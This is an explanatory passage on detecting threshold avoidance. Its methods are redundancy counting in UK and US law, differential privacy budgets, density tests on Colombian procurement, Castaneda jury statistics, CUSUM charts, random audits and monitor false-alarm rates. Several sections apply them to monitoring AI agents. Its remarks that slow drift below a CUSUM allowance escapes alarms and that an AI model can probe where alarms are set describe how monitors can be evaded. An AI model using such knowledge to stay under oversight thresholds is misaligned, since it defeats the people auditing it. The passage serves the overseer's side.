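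Counting later dismissals works well for deciding afterwards what happened, but less well for telling an employer what to do beforehand. An employer that dismisses two people in January can't consult them about eight later dismissals it hasn't yet thought of. The Employment Appeal Tribunal addressed this problem in *Micro Focus Limited v James Mildenhall* (2025). In Britain, an employer must consult if it is "proposing" to dismiss at least 20 people at one establishment within 90 days. The judge held that *Marclean* hadn't changed the meaning of "proposing". If unforeseeable events cause a second batch of dismissals, the employer wasn't proposing both batches when it announced the first.

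The judge also warned tribunals to watch for artificial batches and said they could infer an earlier plan from later dismissals. Under this approach, the 90-day total is evidence of a plan, whereas in *Marclean* the total was enough by itself.

### Who counts as one employer

A total also depends on whose decisions are counted. Mildenhall gave evidence that at least 45 British staff in one part of the Micro Focus business were to lose their jobs, but some of them may have had contracts with other companies in the group. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that only the company's own employees counted, and sent the case back for a tribunal to count them. A group could therefore dismiss 15 people from each of three companies, 45 in total, without reaching the threshold of 20 in any of them.

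Micro Focus also argued that each department had made its own decision, so there was never one proposal to dismiss 20 people. The judge rejected this argument because otherwise any employer could avoid the duty by leaving the decision to its managers. If two departments of one company each decide on the same day to dismiss 15 people, the total is 30.

The American rule goes further than the British one in linking companies. Courts decide whether a subsidiary counts as part of its parent by judging how independent it is, using factors such as shared directors, common personnel policies and actual control. This test is harder to avoid than one based on contracts, but its results are also harder to predict. The American rule is narrower in grouping workplaces. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, warehouses that regularly swap staff may be a single site, but two assembly plants on opposite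 sides of a town are separate sites if they employ different workers, so an employer could lay off 40 people at each plant without owing anybody notice.

### A budget for questions to a database

Some harms can't be found by adding up the sizes of decisions, because the decisions have no obvious size. Suppose a hospital answers researchers' questions about its 400 patients, but refuses any question that covers fewer than 20 people. A researcher asks how many patients have diabetes, and the answer is 61. The researcher then asks how many patients other than the mayor have diabetes, and the answer is 60. Each question covers about 400 people and looks harmless, but the two answers together reveal that the mayor has diabetes.

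The hospital can't solve this by checking each question more carefully, because neither is a problem on its own. Comparing every new question with each earlier one would catch this pair, but would miss a secret that takes three or four answers to work out. Checking every combination is impractical, since fifty questions can be combined in about 10¹⁵ ways.

*Differential privacy* limits the total instead. The hospital adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would have been almost as likely if any one patient had been missing from the database. Formally, a method M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of answers A:

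P(M(D) is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in A)

With ε = 0.1, one person's presence can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. For a count, the hospital can achieve this by adding a random number, typically about 10 in either direction, so a researcher who sees counts of 66 and then 52 learns almost nothing about the mayor.

A researcher could ask both questions 10,000 times and average the answers, which would remove most of the noise and expose the difference of one. The hospital therefore has to add the losses together. Under *basic composition*, the total loss from k questions is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. Fifty questions at 0.1 each give a total of at most 5, which allows a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and so offers hardly any protection. If the hospital sets a budget of 1, it has to stop after ten such questions.

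The sum is an upper limit, and the real loss may be much smaller. A more complex formula lowers the limit for the same 50 questions to about 3.9, if the hospital accepts leaving a further 1 in 100,000 of probability outside the guarantee. With either formula, honest researchers will eventually be refused answers they need, and an AI agent could use up a budget of ten questions in a second.

A budget also fails if the hospital applies it too narrowly. If five researchers each have a budget of 1, they can pool their answers and reach a total loss of 5. Renewing the budget every January has a similar effect, because researchers still know what they learned in earlier years. The safest but least convenient budget covers everyone's questions about the same patients for as long as the data matters.

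### Contracts priced just below a limit

Overseers can sometimes find evidence of avoidance without knowing which decisions belong together. If people adjust their decisions to stay under a threshold, too many will fall just below it and too few just above. The standard test, which the economist Justin McCrary developed in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, measures whether the density of cases jumps at the threshold:

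θ = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

Without manipulation, θ, which measures the jump at the cutoff, should be close to zero. McCrary found no jump in elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates can't precisely control their share of the vote. He did find one in votes within the House, where party leaders can count their supporters beforehand.

A related method estimates how many cases have moved. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, applied it to Colombian government purchases from 2015 to 2026. Public bodies there can use a quick procedure for small purchases, in which they invite bids and take the lowest price. The researchers sorted purchases into bins, each 1% of the limit wide, and fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the limit. They then compared the curve with the five bins just below it:

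B = Σ (nⱼ − cⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of purchases in a bin and cⱼ is the number that the curve predicts. The curve predicted about 8,100 purchases in the five bins, but there were about 57,700, an excess of 49,631, or 86% of the purchases in that range. Public bodies generally have to hold an open tender above a higher limit. Below that limit, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63%.

Contracts might cluster just below a limit because officials like round numbers. Colombia is a good place to test this because its limits depend on each body's budget and on the minimum wage, which changes every January. For the smallest bodies, the limit for small purchases rose from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025. The cluster moved with the limits, and the researchers found no excess at the previous year's limit. They also found none at the tender limit for consulting contracts, which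 go through the same kind of contest at any price.

The test shows that about six in seven of the purchases just below the small-purchase limit are there because of the limit, but it doesn't show which ones or how they got there. An official may have split a larger purchase, trimmed an estimate or moved a purchase from another procedure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for splitting by searching for similar purchases by the same body within 45 days. Purchases just below the limit were no more likely than other small purchases to have such a match. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2%. Splitting therefore seems to explain little of the excess just below the limit.

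The method can't detect purchases split into parts far below the limit. An official who splits a 100-million-peso purchase into five of 20 million adds nothing to the cluster at 36.4 million. The method also needs a lot of data, so a council that issues a dozen felling permits a year can't use it.

Clustering is more informative when combined with other signs. *Recurrent losers* (2026) studies Philippine contracts in markets where some firms may have submitted losing bids only to make a contest look genuine. In the markets with the densest networks of these suspected bidders, 20% of contracts had budgets within 5% below an approval threshold, compared with 10% in markets where the study found no such relationships. Some other clusters of budgets didn't match any threshold, which is a reason to check whether a cluster is near one before drawing conclusions from it.

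### Eleven years of jury lists

A different pattern appears when decisions that should be neutral keep favouring one group. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how Hidalgo County, Texas, chose people for grand juries, which decide whether to charge suspects. Commissioners picked the names themselves. Rodrigo Partida, who had been convicted of burglary, argued that they discriminated against Mexican-Americans, who made up 79.1% of the county's population. Of the 870 people the county had summoned over 11 years, 339 (39%) were Mexican-American.

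If officials draw n people at random from a population in which a proportion p belongs to the group, the number from the group should be close to np. The *standard deviation*, √(np(1 − p)), measures how far it normally strays from that. The test compares the two:

z = (observed − expected) / √(np(1 − p))

The expected number in Hidalgo County was 870 × 0.791, or about 688, with a standard deviation of √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The observed number was 339, about 29 standard deviations below the expected number. According to the Court, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. The probability of a gap this large by chance was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

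With enough cases, the method can detect a much smaller bias. If a list of 20 people had included 13 Mexican-Americans, z would have been about −1.6, which could easily happen by chance, so a judge who examined one list at a time might never have seen a problem. If Mexican-Americans had filled the same 65% of all 870 places, z would have been about −10.

With enough cases, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose an AI model approves 503,000 of one million applications from a group when the expected number is 500,000. The standard deviation is 500, so z is 6, yet the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. An overseer should always report the size of the difference alongside z.

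There is also more than one way to measure the size of a disparity. *Representative Cross Section* (2026) criticises courts for testing whether jury pools represent the community using only *absolute disparity*, the difference in percentage points. If a minority is 4% of the population and 1% of the jury pool, the absolute disparity is only 3 points, but three-quarters of the minority members expected in the pool are missing. The note recommends using both absolute disparity and the proportion missing, together with the standard deviation.

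The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. This is often false for AI, because one faulty instruction can produce 500 identical errors, which are closer to one piece of evidence than to 500. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño allowed for dependence caused by events that affect many public bodies in the same year, the margin of uncertainty around their main estimate became about five times wider. The excess they found still exceeded the wider margin, but a result of three standard deviations would not have.

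### Refunds that rise a little each day

None of these methods is good at noticing gradual change. The *cumulative sum chart*, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, adds up small departures from normal until they become too large to ignore:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest figure, μ is the normal level and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total C can't fall below zero, so a long run of low figures doesn't offset a later rise. An alarm sounds when C reaches a chosen limit h.

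Suppose an online shop's AI agent normally issues 20 refunds a day. The shop sets k at 2 and h at 10.

| Day | Refunds | Refunds minus 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | +1 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | +3 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | +2 | 8 |
| 7 | 26 | +4 | 12 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, although no day would have reached a daily limit of 30. The chart's total was last at zero on day 2, which suggests that the change began on day 3. The shop can start by checking what happened that day, such as a change to the agent's instructions.

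If refunds rise by a steady amount d above normal, the alarm takes about h / (d − k) days. A rise of four a day takes five days to detect, and a rise of three takes ten. A rise of two or less may never be detected. At most, just under kN + h extra refunds can occur in N days without an alarm. Over a year, that is about 740 refunds, or $44,400 at $60 each. The shop could reduce this loss by lowering k, but ordinary busy weeks would then cause more false alarms.

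The normal level, μ, also needs protection from gradual increases. If the shop recalculates it every month from the previous month's refunds, it can rise from 20 to 22, then 24, then 26, and each new level will count as normal. Requiring a person to approve any increase in μ is safer. Some increases will be legitimate, for instance if the shop has twice as many customers as last year.

### Checking 300 cases at random

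All the methods so far need a measurement, such as a price or a number of refunds. If a decision can go wrong in ways that no figure records, somebody has to read some of the files. When a proportion p of cases has a fault, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of cases are faulty, checking 300 randomly chosen cases has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one faulty case. The chance is nearly the same for ten million cases as for 30,000. This makes the method well suited to AI agents, because two people could read 300 actions a day but nobody can read a million.

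Sample checks are much less likely to find rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 deletes a customer's records, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding an example, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every fault. If a fault occurs in 1% of actions and the checker misses it half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 600.

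A larger problem is that the auditor may sample the wrong unit. An auditor could read every felling permit in a town and find nothing wrong, even if a landowner had split one large clearance across ten permits. To find splitting, the auditor should pick landowners at random and look at everything each one did that year. For an AI agent, this means sampling whole tasks, or all of a customer's refunds, instead of single actions.

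The people or systems under review shouldn't know which cases the auditor will choose. If an insurer's doctors learn on Monday which claims an auditor will read on Friday, the audit will show how well they can review claims when they try.

### When most of the people flagged are innocent

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when evasion is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 contain a harmful series of actions. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 95 harmful sessions and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 20 of its alarms is correct. In general, if r is the proportion of harmful cases, s the share of them that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless cases that it flags, the proportion of correct alarms is:

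rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Raising s, the share of harmful sessions caught, hardly helps here. A monitor that caught every harmful session would find only five more a day, and 95% of its alarms would still be false. Reducing f, the false-alarm rate, from 2% to 0.1% would cut false alarms to about 100 a day, and nearly half of all alarms would then be correct. The IRS's search for deposits just under $10,000 had a similar problem.

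A second check can help if it relies on different evidence. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 2,093 flagged sessions, about 90 harmful and 40 harmless ones would remain flagged, assuming the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same unusual but legitimate task misleads both, the second adds little.

Running many tests creates false alarms. The Supreme Court's rule of thumb, which treats a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect, suits a test of a single county. A company that applied it to 10,000 well-behaved agents would expect to flag about 455 by chance at two standard deviations, and about 27 at three.

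### Comparing with the right group

A precise calculation is no use if the expected figure is wrong. In *Castaneda*, Texas argued at a late stage that education explained the gap, since grand jurors had to be able to read and write. The U.S. Supreme Court worked out that Mexican-Americans made up 65% of the adults over 25 with any schooling. Using that figure lowers the expected number from 688 to about 566, and the gap from 29 standard deviations to about 16. That gap is still far too large to be chance, but in a closer case the choice of comparison group would have decided the result.

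The Court preferred the 79.1% figure, partly because nobody at trial had tested the assumptions behind the 65% figure. It also noted that the county checked literacy only after summoning people, so illiteracy should not have affected who was on the list. In general, an overseer should compare the people chosen with those who were eligible at the moment of the choice, before any later stage removed some of them.

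Choosing the period raises similar difficulties. In the Fourth Circuit's *Joseph Clemmie Moultrie, Appellant, v. Joseph R. Martin, Warden, et al* (1982), a prisoner asked the court to focus on the grand jury of 1977, the only year in which all three of the commissioners he complained about had served together. The court refused because the Supreme Court had required evidence from a significant period. The prisoner's request had some basis, since other people had helped compile the earlier lists. But people who can choose the year after seeing the figures will naturally choose the worst one, and a single year has so few names that chance could produce a bad result.

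Two reasonable comparisons of the Colombian purchases measure different things. Purchases that officials had moved below the tender limit attracted 3.5 bidders on average, while those just above it attracted about 7, which suggests that avoiding the open procedure halves competition. But the manipulated purchases had only 0.2 fewer bidders than ordinary purchases of the same value below the limit, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop apparently comes from the less demanding procedure itself, which also reduces competition for honest purchases just below the limit.

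It would also be rash to use an expected figure from another country. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that Italian public bodies manipulated contract values when led by appointed officials but not when led by elected ones. In Colombia, by contrast, elected local governments manipulated small purchases more than appointed national agencies did.

### How people adapt to being measured

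Once people know what an overseer counts, they can shift their activity to things the overseer doesn't count. Colombia bans most public bodies from awarding contracts directly, without competition, for about four months before a presidential election. During the ban, the number of direct contracts falls by 95% compared with other years, but Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that it is about three times its usual level in the two weeks before the ban begins. Small purchases, which remain legal, rise by 18% during the ban. Over the whole cycle there were 26% fewer direct contracts, but with only four elections to study, that could be chance.

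Colombian law lets officials increase a contract's value by up to half after they award it. Of the contracts that officials had kept just below the tender limit, 46% ended up above it. An inspector who looked only at the original values would have recorded all of them as below the limit.

An overseer can respond by measuring what happens just outside the rule, such as activity in the weeks before a ban, use of the procedure that remains open, and the final cost of a contract. Keeping some details secret also helps. People are entitled to know that they need a permit to fell more than 10 trees, but not which landowners the council will audit this year or how much drift will set off an alarm. However, an AI model that makes thousands of attempts can learn from the results roughly where an alarm is set.

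### Showing a pattern and proving intent

The probability of 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ in *Castaneda* is the chance of seeing so few Mexican-Americans if the commissioners had drawn names at random, not the chance that the commissioners were innocent. Nobody claimed they had drawn at random, because Texas law required them to choose. A lower court suggested that the commissioners, who came from the wealthier classes, had picked people like themselves. That would also produce a gap of 29 standard deviations, without any hostility to Mexican-Americans.

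The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this by shifting the burden of proof to Texas. Because the gap was large and the selection method was easy to abuse, the Court presumed discrimination unless the state could explain the gap. Texas called the judge who had appointed the commissioners to testify, but not the commissioners. It pointed out that three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American, but the Court refused to assume that people never discriminate against their own group. Partida won by five votes to four. The Court added that a similar gap might be explained in another case.

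This arrangement is fair when one side has the records, and the WARN Act treats employers similarly. It is less fair to someone who can't explain a pattern, such as a shopkeeper with no record of what determined the size of each deposit. It also works only against an identifiable decision-maker. In Colombia, the excess of 49,631 purchases was spread across more than 2,000 public bodies, and the statistics don't show which officials were responsible.

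Many of those officials may have done nothing illegal. About 12,600 of the purchases were priced at exactly the limit, which the law allows, and an official may have ordered slightly less paper to avoid weeks of administrative work. An investigator would need evidence specific to a purchase to accuse the official of evasion, such as an earlier estimate for the same goods that was above the limit.
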